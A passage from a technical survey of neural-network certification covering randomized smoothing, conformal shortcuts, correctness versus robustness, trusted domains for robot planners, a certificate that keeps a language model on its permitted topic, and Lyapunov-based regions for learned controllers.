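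Even a better verifier cannot certify a property that is false somewhere in the region. When Ladner and Althoff replaced one word in a sentence with a synonym, GPT-2's prediction of the next word changed in 21% of cases. In those cases, no verifier can prove that the prediction stays the same across a region containing both versions of the sentence.

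## Certificates that hold with a stated probability

Verifiers need access to a network's weights, and they are often too slow or too imprecise for large networks. Randomized smoothing avoids both problems by running the network on many noisy copies of the input and taking the most common output. It needs only the network's outputs, so the same procedure works for a network of any size or design. However, each certificate has a small, stated chance of being false, and it applies to the smoothing procedure as a whole rather than to the network alone.

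### Randomized smoothing

Take a classifier $f$ and an input $x$. Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every coordinate of $x$ gives a noisy copy, which $f$ then labels. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the label that $f$ gives most often:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\,P\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)$$

Let $A$ be that label and $p_A$ its probability. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if $p_A>1/2$, then $g$ returns $A$ for every input within a Euclidean distance of

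$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28, so a 90% majority at $\sigma=0.5$ gives a radius of 0.64.

Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so software estimates it from samples. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, describe the standard procedure:

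1. Draw a small batch of noisy copies and take the most common label as $A$.
2. Draw a much larger fresh batch of $n$ copies and count the votes for $A$.
3. Compute the Clopper–Pearson lower bound $\underline{p_A}$, the value of $p_A$ at which a count at least this high would have only probability $\alpha$.
4. If $\underline{p_A}$ exceeds 1/2, return $A$ and the radius $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p_A})$. Otherwise abstain.

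The fresh batch matters because a label that won the first vote may have won partly by luck. The error probability $\alpha$ is taken over the random draws of noise for one input.

The formula follows from a worst-case argument. Move the centre of the noise from $x$ to a point at distance $d$. Some noisy copies become more likely and others less likely, and the change depends only on how far a copy lies along the direction of the move. The inputs that $f$ labels $A$ may form a region of any shape, but the region has probability $p_A$ under the noise around $x$. It loses the most probability if it consists of the copies furthest back, which means everything behind a flat boundary at right angles to the move. The problem then has only one dimension. The boundary lies $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ standard deviations ahead of $x$, and the move uses up $d/\sigma$ of them. Label $A$ therefore keeps a probability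 of at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right)$$

This stays above 1/2 as long as $d<\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. The only property of $f$ that the argument uses is that it gives a particular noisy copy the same label wherever the noise is centred.

### How the sample count caps the radius

Even a unanimous vote cannot prove that $p_A=1$. If all $n$ copies get label $A$, the lower bound solves $p^n=\alpha$, so $\underline{p_A}=\alpha^{1/n}$. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $\alpha=0.001$, the largest possible radius is:

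| Samples, all agreeing | Lower bound on $p_A$ | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 2.17 |

Each tenfold increase in computation adds less to the certifiable radius than the one before. At this noise level, 10,000 samples cannot certify the 8/255 box around a small colour image, because that requires a radius of about 1.74.

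The radius also shrinks considerably when a few copies get a different label. If 10 of 1,000 do, it falls from 1.23 to about 0.99. The procedure abstains if fewer than about 550 of the 1,000 copies get the same label.

A larger $\sigma$ raises the cap in proportion but makes the copies harder to classify. Lin and colleagues report that standard smoothing at $\sigma=0.5$ gave a correct label and some positive radius for 63.4% of CIFAR-10 images. It reached a radius of 0.5 for 41.4% of images and a radius of 1 for 21.8%. With 100,000 samples, disagreement among the votes keeps most of these radii well below the cap.

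### Which noise, and a network that can tolerate it

Those figures come from a network whose training included noisy images. With a network trained only on clean images, the 63.4% fell to 8.4%, and on the larger ImageNet photographs the 56.5% fell to 0.4%. The theorem holds for any classifier, but the certificates are useful only if the classifier can still classify noisy images accurately.

The noise also doesn't have to cover every input feature. In *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, Li (2026) studied language models that read a text description of network traffic and decide whether it is an attack. An attacker can directly set some features, such as packet sizes and port numbers, but not others, such as the number of bytes a server sends back. Li added noise only to the directly controllable features, 14 to 27 of them depending on the dataset.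 On one dataset, CIC-IDS-2018, the abstention rate was 68% with noise on every feature and 8% with noise on only the controllable ones.

The comparison overstates the benefit of choosing the right features. It gave differences in certified accuracy of up to 72 percentage points, but both versions used models trained with noise on the controllable features alone, which put the version with noise on every feature at a disadvantage. When Li trained that version's model with noise on every feature, the advantage on CIC-IDS-2018 shrank to between 4 and 19 points. Noise on a random selection of features, with matching training, came within 2 points on average. Most of the gain therefore came from using the same noise in training and certification.

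Because noise is added to only some features, the certificate does not cover changes to the others, including timing patterns that an attacker could influence through sustained behaviour.

Because every vote requires a run of a language model, Li used only 200 samples. At $\sigma=0.25$ and $\alpha=0.001$, this caps the certified radius at 0.46. If an attacker can shift each of 14 features by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, a Euclidean ball needs a radius of 0.19 to cover every possible change, well within the cap. For shifts of 0.15 the ball needs a radius of 0.56, so no input could get a certificate covering them at that noise level, even from a unanimous vote.

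### Discarding low-confidence votes

A network is often unsure about a noisy copy. Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *AuditVotes*, discard every copy on which the network's confidence is below a threshold, then put $A$'s share of the remaining votes into the usual radius formula. They proposed this mainly for networks that classify the nodes of a graph, and extended it to images. They present a theorem that the resulting radius is valid for any filter that depends only on the noisy copy.

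Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, showed that it is not. The share of remaining votes is a ratio:

$$\frac{P(\text{kept and labelled }A)}{P(\text{kept})}$$

The worst-case argument limits how fast the numerator can change as the centre of the noise moves, but it does not limit the ratio in the same way, because the denominator changes too. If a filter discards nine in ten copies and 90% of the rest are labelled $A$, the formula uses 0.9, although only 9% of all copies were both kept and labelled $A$.

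Their simplest counterexample takes a single number as input and uses $\sigma=1$. The filter keeps noisy copies below $-1$, which get label 0, and those above 1, which get label 1. For an input of $-0.1$, 18.4% of copies fall below $-1$ and 13.6% above 1. Label 0 therefore has 57.6% of the kept votes, and the formula gives a radius of 0.19. By symmetry, however, the winning label changes at zero, only 0.1 away.

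The repair is to count discarded copies in the total. Let $s_A$ be the probability that a copy is kept and labelled $A$, and $s_B$ the same for the runner-up. A valid radius for the filtered vote is

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(s_A)-\Phi^{-1}(s_B)\right)$$

In the example this is $\frac12(-0.9+1.1)=0.1$, exactly the distance to the change.

Khilji and colleagues then tested the image classifier that Lai and colleagues had released, with $\sigma=0.25$ and a confidence threshold of 0.9. On CIFAR-10, the original formula counted 60% of images as correct with a radius above 0.5. The valid formula gave 32% for the same filtered classifier, which is lower than the 39% from ordinary smoothing without a filter.

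They also looked for actual label changes inside the radii from the original formula. They picked 128 images from a newer test set without looking at the model's outputs, and an attack found a label change for 12 of them. They confirmed each change with 250,000 fresh samples at both the original and the altered image. The altered images were near the edge, at 86% to 99% of the claimed radius.

These experiments used one trained network and one noise level. The original formula is safe for filters whose kept inputs form a convex set, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. The filter in the counterexample keeps two separate pieces, so its set is not convex. Khilji and colleagues did not examine the certificate for graphs, which may have the same weakness because it also starts from shares of the kept votes.

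### The cost, and a shortcut through an approximation

Ordinary smoothing is slow because every new input needs its own vote. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cohen and colleagues used up to 100,000 samples per ImageNet image, which took about 110 seconds on one graphics processor. Certifying all 50,000 test images at that rate would take more than 1,500 hours. Lin and colleagues measured 691 seconds for one small image on a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer.

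Lin and colleagues' own method, Laplace-bridged smoothing, cut this to 1.4 seconds. It runs the network once on the clean input and calculates how the output would respond to small changes. From this it builds a simple probability distribution that should resemble the network's outputs under noise. The software then draws its 100,000 votes from that distribution, which takes far less computation than running the network, and applies the usual lower bound and radius formula.

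Lin and colleagues say that the method preserves the formal guarantee, but the error probability covers only the draws from the approximating distribution. The radius includes no allowance for the difference between that distribution and the network's real votes. They prove that one step of the approximation becomes accurate as the spread of the outputs shrinks, but they don't derive a correction for a particular input from this result.

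Their results suggest that the difference is large. For networks trained on clean CIFAR-10 images, real votes at $\sigma=0.5$ gave a correct label and a positive radius for 8.4% of images, whereas the approximation did so for 85.4%. With 100,000 samples, real voting would miss few inputs where $p_A$ exceeds 1/2, so sampling error cannot explain the gap. The approximation also assumes small noise, but at this noise level a typical noise vector for a CIFAR-10 image has a Euclidean length of about 28. Until someone bounds the approximation error, these radii are better read as estimates than as certificates.

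### Guarantees that hold on average

Two other shortcuts use conformal prediction, a general way to set a threshold from held-out calibration inputs. Suppose a maker has computed an error score for each of 99 such inputs. If the next input comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. That score therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th smallest calibration score. Instead of a single label, a classifier can return every label that scores no higher than this threshold. This set has at least a 90% chance of containing the correct label even if the classifier is poor, although a poor classifier returns large sets.

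That 90% is an average over inputs, so it may not hold for a particular group, such as photographs taken at night. In ordinary smoothing the input is fixed and only the noise is random, so the stated probability applies equally to a rare input, a difficult one or one that an attacker chose. Only a per-input certificate like this can establish that a particular ball belongs to the validity region, though an average guarantee can limit how often a system wrongly accepts an input.

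RRISE, a method by Park and colleagues, trains a second network to predict $p_A$ from the clean input in a single run. It compares these predictions with lower bounds from real votes on calibration inputs and finds an offset $\delta$ large enough to correct most overestimates. The radius for a new input is $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(q-\delta)$, where $q$ is the prediction. On four image datasets, the share of images with a correct label and a positive radius was within 0.84 percentage points of the share obtained with 10,000 real votes per image. Because the preparation takes a lot of computation, the method saves computation overall only after 50,000 to 100,000 inputs.

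The main comparison allowed both RRISE and ordinary voting a 25% failure probability. For RRISE, the predicted lower bound could therefore be too high on a quarter of all inputs. On Tiny ImageNet, only 27.4% of images got both a correct label and a positive radius, so the guarantee would still hold if most of those radii were unsupported. The actual failure rate may be much lower. The guarantee also requires new inputs to resemble the calibration inputs, and an attacker's inputs may not.

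*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) deals with attacks explicitly. Its proxy certificate is a rule that takes little compute, such as accepting an input if the network's confidence on one noisy copy exceeds a threshold. A false approval occurs when the rule accepts an altered input whose label has changed. The method picks the lowest threshold that keeps the average rate of false approvals below a chosen limit.

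With 999 calibration inputs and a limit of 5%, the basic calculation allows 49 false approvals in the calibration set, since $(49+1)/1000=5\%$. To cover attacks, one version of the method tightens the limit with the same worst-case formula as smoothing. For a radius of 0.14 and $\sigma=0.5$, the limit falls from 5% to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(0.05)-0.28)$, or about 2.7%, which allows 26 false approvals.

In their ImageNet experiment, the three options compared as follows. The totals include 50 runs to choose the label.

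| Method | Inputs certified | Network runs per input | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary smoothing | 70.1% | 2,000 | For each input |
| Proxy alone | 56.1% | 51 | On average |
| Proxy, then smoothing if it rejects | 72.4% | 829 | On average |

The 5% limit is a share of all inputs, so if the proxy accepts 56% of them, up to 9% of those acceptances could be false. Zargarbashi and colleagues add that the limit holds on average over possible calibration sets, so the rate can be higher for a particular set.

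### Querying a region without smoothing

Sampling can also test a claim about the original model, but a finite number of samples shows much less in that case. In *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024) applied sampling to local explanations, which are simple rules, often weighted sums of the inputs, that approximate a complicated model near one example. A bank might use one to tell an applicant which factors decided a loan. The researchers wanted to find the largest box around the example in which the explanation stays faithful, meaning its output is within a set amount, such as 0.25, of the model's.

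The algorithm queries points in a box. If it finds no violation, it tries a larger box; otherwise, it tries a smaller one. The simplest version picks the points uniformly at random. Another version starts from scattered points and concentrates further queries around those where the explanation fits worst, which helps when there are thousands of inputs.

For uniform queries, the probability of missing the worst violations is at most $e^{-QF}$, where $Q$ is the number of queries and $F$ is the share of the region that those violations fill. If they fill 1% of the region, the probability that 1,000 queries miss them is less than 0.005%. If they fill a millionth of it, the bound for the same number of queries is 99.9%, which gives almost no assurance. Nobody knows $F$ in advance, so Dhurandhar and colleagues estimate it from the queries, which may have missed the violations.

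If 1,000 queries drawn uniformly from the region find no violations, we can be 95% confident, without further assumptions, that violations fill less than about 0.3% of it. That share can still include the inputs that matter most. In 1,000 dimensions, an inner box 99% as wide as the full one has only 0.004% of its volume, so violations could fill the entire inner box and stay within the bound.

Smoothing avoids this limit. An arbitrary model's output can change abruptly between any two queries, but averaging over noise makes the vote shares change slowly, so samples around one point support a claim about a whole ball. In a test with 10 inputs and a true half-width of 0.1, the adaptive version's average half-width was 0.142 with 10 queries per region and 0.1 with 10,000. Another version still averaged 0.117 with 10,000 queries, so its average box was too large.

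A known limit on how fast the model's output can change removes the problem near the example. If the model has Lipschitz constant $L$ and the explanation's weights have Euclidean length $a$, the difference between their outputs grows by at most $L+a$ per unit of distance. If the outputs agree at the example, $L=2$, $a=0.5$, and the allowed difference is 0.25, the explanation is guaranteed to be faithful out to a distance of 0.1, without any queries.

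## From an unchanged output to a correct one

A robustness certificate proves only that a network's label is constant throughout a ball around an input, so the certified label can be wrong. Suppose a network labels a scan "healthy" although it shows a tumour, and a verifier proves that the label does not change within a radius of 2/255. The network then labels every scan in that ball "healthy", including those that still show the tumour.

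Some researchers use a stricter definition of local robustness. The usual one, as in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026), compares the label of each input $x'$ in the ball with the network's own label at the centre $x$. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) compares it with the centre's true label $y_0$ instead:

$$\arg\max f(x')=\arg\max f(x)\qquad\text{or}\qquad \arg\max f(x')=y_0$$

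Using the true label $y_0$ rules out a misclassified centre, but $y_0$ is available for test images and not for inputs that arrive in operation. A system that checks robustness at run time can therefore only check that the predicted label is constant across the ball. Neither definition guarantees that the centre's true label is correct for the rest of the ball.

### When the true label changes inside the ball

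Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that an unchanged label may not be correct. They studied a published network that classifies handwritten digits. For 87% of test digits, its label was correct and provably stayed the same when no pixel changed by more than 0.4, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. They then searched within that limit for images that people would read as a different digit.

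The researchers' program compared a test digit with slightly shifted and rotated images of other digits, picked the closest, and used it to alter the test digit within the allowed radius. One of them also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labelled the altered images, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. At radius 0.4, 37% of the program's alterations and 88% of the handmade ones succeeded.

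The network kept the original label on 96% of the program's 100 images, much as the proof would suggest. It agreed with the human labels on only 63% of those images, and on 12% of the handmade ones. The proof is mathematically correct, but it assumes that the digit stays the same throughout the ball, which is false for many digits.

A radius of 0.4 is unusually large. It lets a black pixel rise to 0.4 and a white one fall to 0.6, which removes most of the contrast. At 0.5, a uniformly grey image lies in the ball around every digit, so no network could be correct throughout the balls around two different digits. The usual radius for small colour photographs is 8/255, or about 0.03. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which changes of 25/255, about three times that radius, reliably misled people about such photographs. Certificates at 8/255 are therefore much less exposed to this problem,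 though nobody has shown that they are free of it.

Training a network to resist attacks can make it err more often on images altered so that people label them differently. In a test of several networks on such images, each altered by up to 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with the new human label on 33% of them, and a network trained to withstand changes of that size agreed on none.

Choosing a better radius does not fully solve the problem, because simple distances do not reliably measure how much an image's content has changed. In one photograph, a change with a Euclidean length of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same length is imperceptible. A network that ignores every change of that length will fail to recognize the pineapple.

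A distance that always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes would avoid this, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding one is as hard as solving the classification task. With such a distance, we could classify every image correctly by storing one labelled example of each class and giving each new image the label of the nearest example.

### Counterexamples that an expert would accept

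A network can also fail a robustness check without making a mistake. Some handwritten zeros look like sixes. If a small change to such an image changes the network's output from 0 to 6, a verifier reports a violation, although a person might accept either label.

Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, measured how often this happens. They collected the counterexamples that α,β-CROWN found for networks that classify digits and small photographs. In place of an expert, they used 9 other digit classifiers and 13 other photograph classifiers, and accepted any label that about 30% of them gave. For one digit network at radius 0.03, 48 of 695 counterexamples (6.9%) were acceptable by this standard.

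The researchers then checked these judgements by eye. Of the 48 counterexamples judged acceptable, 13 were real errors, while 44 of those judged to be errors were acceptable. That makes 79 acceptable counterexamples, or 11.4%. (The paper gives 12.86%, which does not match its counts.) For one photograph network, 35 of 615 were acceptable, or 5.7%.

They also tried a more lenient property, which lets the network give any label that the other classifiers consider plausible for the original digit. Under this property, only 22 of 682 counterexamples were acceptable to a person. However, the number of successful proofs rose only from 294 to 307 out of 993 digits. For this network, most violations were real errors, so a better definition of correctness enlarged the certified region only slightly.

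### What can define the right answer for a region

To prove correctness over a region, developers need to specify the right answer for every input in it. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) argues that this is unrealistic for many tasks neural networks perform. Nobody can define mathematically which images show a cat, so developers use learning instead.

A few tasks have a reference, such as the lookup table for aircraft collision avoidance. For others, people can write a formal property with a condition on the input and another on the output. A proof of the property guarantees only what the output condition requires. *AutoSpec* (2024) points out that any network satisfies a specification that allows every output.

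*AutoSpec* compares specifications with labelled data. If a data point meets a specification's input condition but its true output violates the output condition, the specification is wrong at that point. If a point meets no input condition, the specifications don't cover it. This comparison can expose errors in a specification only at the data points.

A model of how inputs arise can supply the right answers for a continuous region. Yang and Rinard (2019), in *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, considered a camera above an idealised road. A network receives a 32 by 32 pixel image and estimates the camera's sideways offset and viewing angle. The camera's position determines both the image and the right answer, so the researchers could work from positions instead of images:

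1. Divide all positions into 960,000 small cells. Each cell gives a range for the true answer.
2. Calculate the range of values that each pixel can take within the cell. These ranges form a box of images.
3. Use a verifier to bound the network's output over the box.
4. Compare the output range with the range of true answers.

For example, if the true offset lies between 10.0 and 10.1 and the output between 9.8 and 10.4, the error is at most 0.4. Repeating this for all cells took about 15 hours on 40 processors. The offset error was at most 12.66 on a range 80 units wide, and below 2.65 for 99% of positions. Sampling found an error of 9.12, so the large worst-case bound reflects a real weakness in the network.

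This proof of correctness applies only to a scene with two variables and an exact formula for the image. Real roads have shadows, rain and other cars. *Generate and Verify* (2020) replaces the formula with a second neural network trained to generate an image from a description of the scene. This allows richer scenes, but the proof then covers only images the second network generates, which may differ from real camera images.

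### A labelled point and a limit on change

When there is no reference or model, makers can start from a data point with a known answer and assume a limit on how fast the truth changes around it. Let $g(x)$ be the true answer and $f(x)$ the network's output, both numbers. At a data point $c$, the network's error is $e$. Suppose that $f$ and $g$ have Lipschitz constants $L_f$ and $L_g$. At a distance $d$ from $c$,

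$$|f(x)-g(x)|\le |f(x)-f(c)|+|f(c)-g(c)|+|g(c)-g(x)|\le e+(L_f+L_g)\,d$$

If the specification allows an error of up to $t$, the network meets it everywhere within a radius of

$$r=\frac{t-e}{L_f+L_g}$$

With $e=0.02$, $t=0.1$ and $L_f+L_g=4$, the radius is $0.08/4=0.02$. Under the maximum-coordinate distance, the ball is a box with sides of 0.04, so 25 fit along each edge of a unit cube. Covering the cube in $d$ dimensions takes $25^d$ boxes, each with a labelled point at its centre. That is 15,625 points in three dimensions, 244 million in six and about 95 trillion in ten.

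Bounding the change in the difference $f-g$ directly helps far more than making the network more accurate. Even with no error at the data points, the radius grows only to 0.025, and ten dimensions still need about 10 trillion points. But if the network follows the truth closely, the two change together and their difference varies slowly. With a constant of 0.4 for the difference instead of 4, the radius is 0.2, so three boxes along each edge are enough and ten dimensions need 59,049 points.

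The formula does not apply directly to classifiers, because the true label changes abruptly from one class to another. Makers would instead have to assume that the label stays the same within some distance of each labelled example. The resulting certified balls are often too small to be useful. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) describes an image of the digit 1 whose nearest neighbour among 6,000 training images of that digit is 0.53 away, measured by the largest difference in any one pixel. An adversarial example exists at a distance of 0.2, so no certified ball around the image can reach that neighbour.

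Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, instead define a region as all the inputs that switch certain neurons on or off in a pattern typical of one class. They could verify regions of this kind that included 84% of the digit data. Such a region extends much further than a ball, but the proof again shows only that the network gives every input in the region the same label. It remains an assumption that every input with the pattern really shows that digit.

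### Trusted domains around training data

Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, applied the argument about the difference $f-g$ to robots. Their network predicts a robot's next state from its current state and the control signal. The trusted domain is the union of balls around the training points, after they exclude points with unusually large errors. Within this domain, the prediction error is at most

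$$\varepsilon = L\,b+e$$

where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the error, $b$ is the greatest distance from any point of the domain to its nearest training point, and $e$ is the largest error at those points. In a one-dimensional example, $L=0.19$, $b=0.36$ and $e=0.12$ give a bound of about 0.19.

The planner keeps each step at least $\varepsilon$ inside the domain, so a prediction error cannot carry the robot out of it. Under the researchers' conditions on $L$ and the balls' radius $r$, the planner can check this simply by finding a training point within $r-\varepsilon$ of the planned state and control. The robot also corrects its course after every step, which keeps it within $\varepsilon$ of the plan.

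For a simulated quadrotor, the tracking error was guaranteed not to exceed 0.134, and the largest observed error was about 0.01. A planner that ignored the trusted domain had a maximum error of 10.6 on average and 153 in the worst case. In another test with obstacles, the quadrotor followed 500 plans from the trusted domain without a collision. There were 9 million training points for 12 state and control variables, so a grid of that size would have fewer than four points per variable. This was enough because the estimated $L$ was only about 0.2.

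All of this depends on $L$, which Knuth and colleagues estimate from samples. They draw batches of point pairs, calculate how fast the error changes between the points in each pair, and record the highest rate in each batch. They then fit these maxima with a probability distribution that has an upper limit, and use that limit plus a margin as $L$. The method needs three such constants, each with a stated confidence of 97.5%, so the overall confidence is about 93%.

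That figure holds only if the fitted distribution is correct, and the theory behind it applies as the batches become infinitely large. The samples could all miss a narrow region where the error changes steeply, which would make the estimate too low.

### Two systems that fit the same data

In *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove that this difficulty is unavoidable. They consider a robot with an approximate simulator and a few observations of how the real robot moves in a single step. A certifier receives a plan, which is a fixed sequence of control signals. It must either decline or return a "tube", which gives a set of possible states for each moment and should contain the robot's real path. If the tube avoids all obstacles, the plan is safe.

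Suppose the plan passes through a state with no observation nearby. The researchers construct two possible real systems that are identical except in a small neighbourhood of that state. In one, a smooth bump pushes the robot a distance $a$ to one side. In the other, it pushes the robot the same distance to the opposite side. The bump is zero at every observation, so both systems fit the data equally well. After this step, the two robots are $2a$ apart.

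A deterministic certifier receives the same data in both cases, so it must give the same answer. If it returns a tube, the tube must contain both robots, so its half-width is at least $a$. Nothing in the data limits $a$, so no finite tube is wide enough for every system that fits the data. Any finite set of tests can also miss a fault caused by a similar bump in the network, but here the uncertainty is about the system the network is supposed to predict.

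Huang and colleagues call the result a trilemma. A certifier cannot do all of the following once a plan leaves the data:

- return a tube that is valid for every system consistent with the data
- keep the tube's width finite
- make no assumption about the simulator's error away from the data

If the error is smooth and bounded, a finite tube is possible, but it still has a minimum width, which depends on how strongly later steps amplify a small difference.

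ForeReach requires a Lipschitz bound on the simulator's error from an outside source, such as a physical analysis with known parameter ranges. It rejects the bound if two observations contradict it. Otherwise, it calculates a tube, and declines if the tube touches an obstacle or leaves the domain where the bound is supposed to hold.

The experiments, all in simulation, compared this with a common alternative that fits one error bound to all the observations. In a simple point-mass system, the alternative certified every plan that entered a region without data. None of its tubes contained the real path, and half of the certified plans were unsafe. ForeReach certified none of these plans but certified 99.8% of the safe plans that stayed near the data.

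In a vehicle model, adding observations from the same corridor made the alternative worse outside that corridor. The share of its tubes that contained the real path there fell from 42% with 25 observations to 4.5% with 400, because the extra observations narrowed the tubes without providing any information about the region outside.

The researchers also tested ForeReach on plans from a learned policy. They ran 45,000 evaluations and divided the plans into quarters by their greatest distance from the data. ForeReach declined 5.1% of the plans in the nearest quarter and 95.9% in the farthest. When the researchers placed the same number of observations along the policy's usual routes, the share of safe plans that ForeReach certified rose from 69.5% to 97.1%. A maker with a limited budget may therefore gain more from choosing where to collect data than from collecting more of it.

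The weak point is the outside bound, which data can refute but cannot confirm between observations. In one test, the researchers supplied a value at least 31.7 times too small. No pair of observations contradicted it, so the method accepted it, calculated a tube that was too narrow, and certified a plan that hit the obstacle. Even after the researchers halved the wrong value, the check rejected it in only 9 of 140 conditions.

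### Certifying that a language model stays on topic

The right answer is even harder to define for a language model, and some researchers certify a weaker property of the output instead. For example, a health chatbot should refuse to help with tax fraud even when an attacker words the request cleverly. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) presents a certificate that limits the probability of an off-topic response $y$ for every possible prompt $x$, not just for prompts in a ball.

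The method, VALID, adds a small guide model that learns only from texts on the permitted topic. The main model proposes a response with probability $L(y|x)$. The guide, which never receives the prompt, assigns the same response a probability $G(y)$. For a response of $N$ tokens, the system accepts only if

$$L(y|x)\le 2^{kN}\,G(y)$$

where $k$ sets the strictness. If the response fails, the main model tries again, up to $T$ times, and then the system abstains.

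The guarantee follows because, in any one attempt, the system can return $y$ only if the inequality holds. The probability of returning $y$ is therefore at most $2^{kN}G(y)$ in one attempt and at most $T \cdot 2^{kN}G(y)$ over $T$ attempts. This bound does not depend on the prompt, so rewording the prompt cannot raise it.

For a response of 20 tokens, with $k=5$ and one attempt, the bound is $(32/1000)^{20}$, or about $10^{-30}$, if the guide gives each token a probability of 1/1000. If the guide gives each token 1/20, the formula exceeds 1 and imposes no limit, as it should for a response on the permitted topic.

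Emde and colleagues tested the method on medical questions with an 8-billion-parameter main model and a 184-million-parameter guide. Without a certificate, the main model scored 73.4% on the benchmark PubMedQA. With a certificate, they counted an answer only if it was correct and the system would accept the reference response. The score was 66.7% with a limit of $10^{-5}$ on the probability of each off-topic response in their test set, and 47.7% with a limit of $10^{-10}$.

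The limit applies to each response separately. Emde and colleagues suggest that a service with 10 requests per second could use a limit of about $10^{-9}$ to keep off-topic responses to roughly one a year. But if a thousand different off-topic responses each had that probability, the service would produce more than 300 a year. Nobody can list all off-topic responses, so they check the limit on a finite sample, and a response outside the sample may exceed it.

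The certificate also doesn't guarantee that an on-topic answer is true. The guide is a weak model that often cannot distinguish a sentence from a similar one with the opposite meaning, so a false medical answer can pass as easily as a correct one. Because the guide does not take the prompt into account, even an off-topic exchange can pass. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax chatbot that answers "Once a year" when a user asks how often to shower. The response can pass because it would be fine for a question about tax returns.

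## Certified regions for learned controllers and surrogate models

Unlike an image classifier, a controller influences its own next input. A network that flies a drone reads the drone's state (its position, speed and tilt), sets the motors, and so helps to determine the state it reads next. Even if each action is acceptable by itself, the sequence can carry the drone out of the region where the makers checked the network. A controller's validity region therefore needs to be forward invariant, meaning that a system that starts inside the region stays inside it.

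A machine with one state variable is enough to show how such a region works. Let $x$ be its position relative to a target at zero, and suppose that in each time step it moves from $x$ to $2x+x^3+u$, where $u$ is the controller's action. Without control it runs away from the target. If a network has learned the action $u=-1.5x$, the next state $x'$ is

$$x'=0.5x+x^3$$

The machine moves from 0.7 to 0.693, 0.679 and 0.653, and gradually approaches zero. From 0.8, it moves to 0.912, 1.215 and 2.399, and keeps moving away from zero. The region of attraction is the set of all starting states from which the system converges to its target. Here it contains every $x$ with $|x|<0.707$.

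### Lyapunov functions and sublevel sets

A Lyapunov function $V$ reduces this question about all future time to a check of a single step. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step, much as friction drains the energy of a swinging pendulum. For the example, take $V(x)=x^2$. One step later its value is

$$V(x')=x^2(0.5+x^2)^2$$

This is smaller than $V(x)$ when $0.5+x^2<1$, which again gives $|x|<0.707$.

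A sublevel set contains all states where $V$ lies below a chosen level $\rho$. For $\rho=0.49$, it is the interval $|x|<0.7$. Each step from inside this interval multiplies $V$ by less than 0.981, so the next state is also in the interval. The same bound therefore applies at every later step, and $V$ shrinks towards zero.

Verifiers usually work on boxes, so it is tempting to prove that $V$ falls throughout a box and then certify the whole box. A system with two variables shows why this fails:

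$$x_1'=1.5x_2,\qquad x_2'=0.25x_1,\qquad V=x_1^2+4x_2^2$$

After one step, $V$ equals $0.25x_1^2+2.25x_2^2$, which is lower than before everywhere except at the target. But a state can still leave the box where both variables lie between $-1$ and 1. For example, $(0,1)$ moves to $(1.5,0)$, outside the box, while $V$ falls from 4 to 2.25. If there is a wall at $x_1=1.2$, or the equations are accurate only inside the box, the proof gives no guarantee after that step.

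A sublevel set that fits inside the box avoids the problem. The lowest value of $V$ on the edge of the box is 1, at $(1,0)$, so the makers can certify the ellipse $V<1$. No state can leave it, because $V$ would have to rise. The ellipse covers 39% of the box.

A learned $V$ may also have low values outside the box, and a system that moves in discrete steps could jump there. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, rule out such jumps with a second, larger box that contains every state reachable in one step from the first. They find the lowest value of $V$ in the region between the two boxes and certify a sublevel set with a threshold just below that value.

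Asking for a decrease on the whole box can also be too strict. In the one-variable example, $V$ rises between 0.707 and 1, so a verifier would refute the claim for the box from $-1$ to 1 even though it contains a good region. In their tutorial on the verifier α,β-CROWN, Li and colleagues therefore check a weaker condition for every $x$ in the box $B$:

$$V(x)\ge\rho\quad\text{or}\quad\big(V(x')\le(1-\kappa)V(x)\ \text{and}\ x'\in B\big)$$

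States where $V$ exceeds $\rho$ pass automatically. From every other state, $V$ must fall by at least a fraction $\kappa$ and the system must stay in the box. The example passes with $\rho=0.49$ and $\kappa=0.01$. The verifier bounds the controller, the equations of motion and $V$ as one combined function.

### Training the controller and its certificate together

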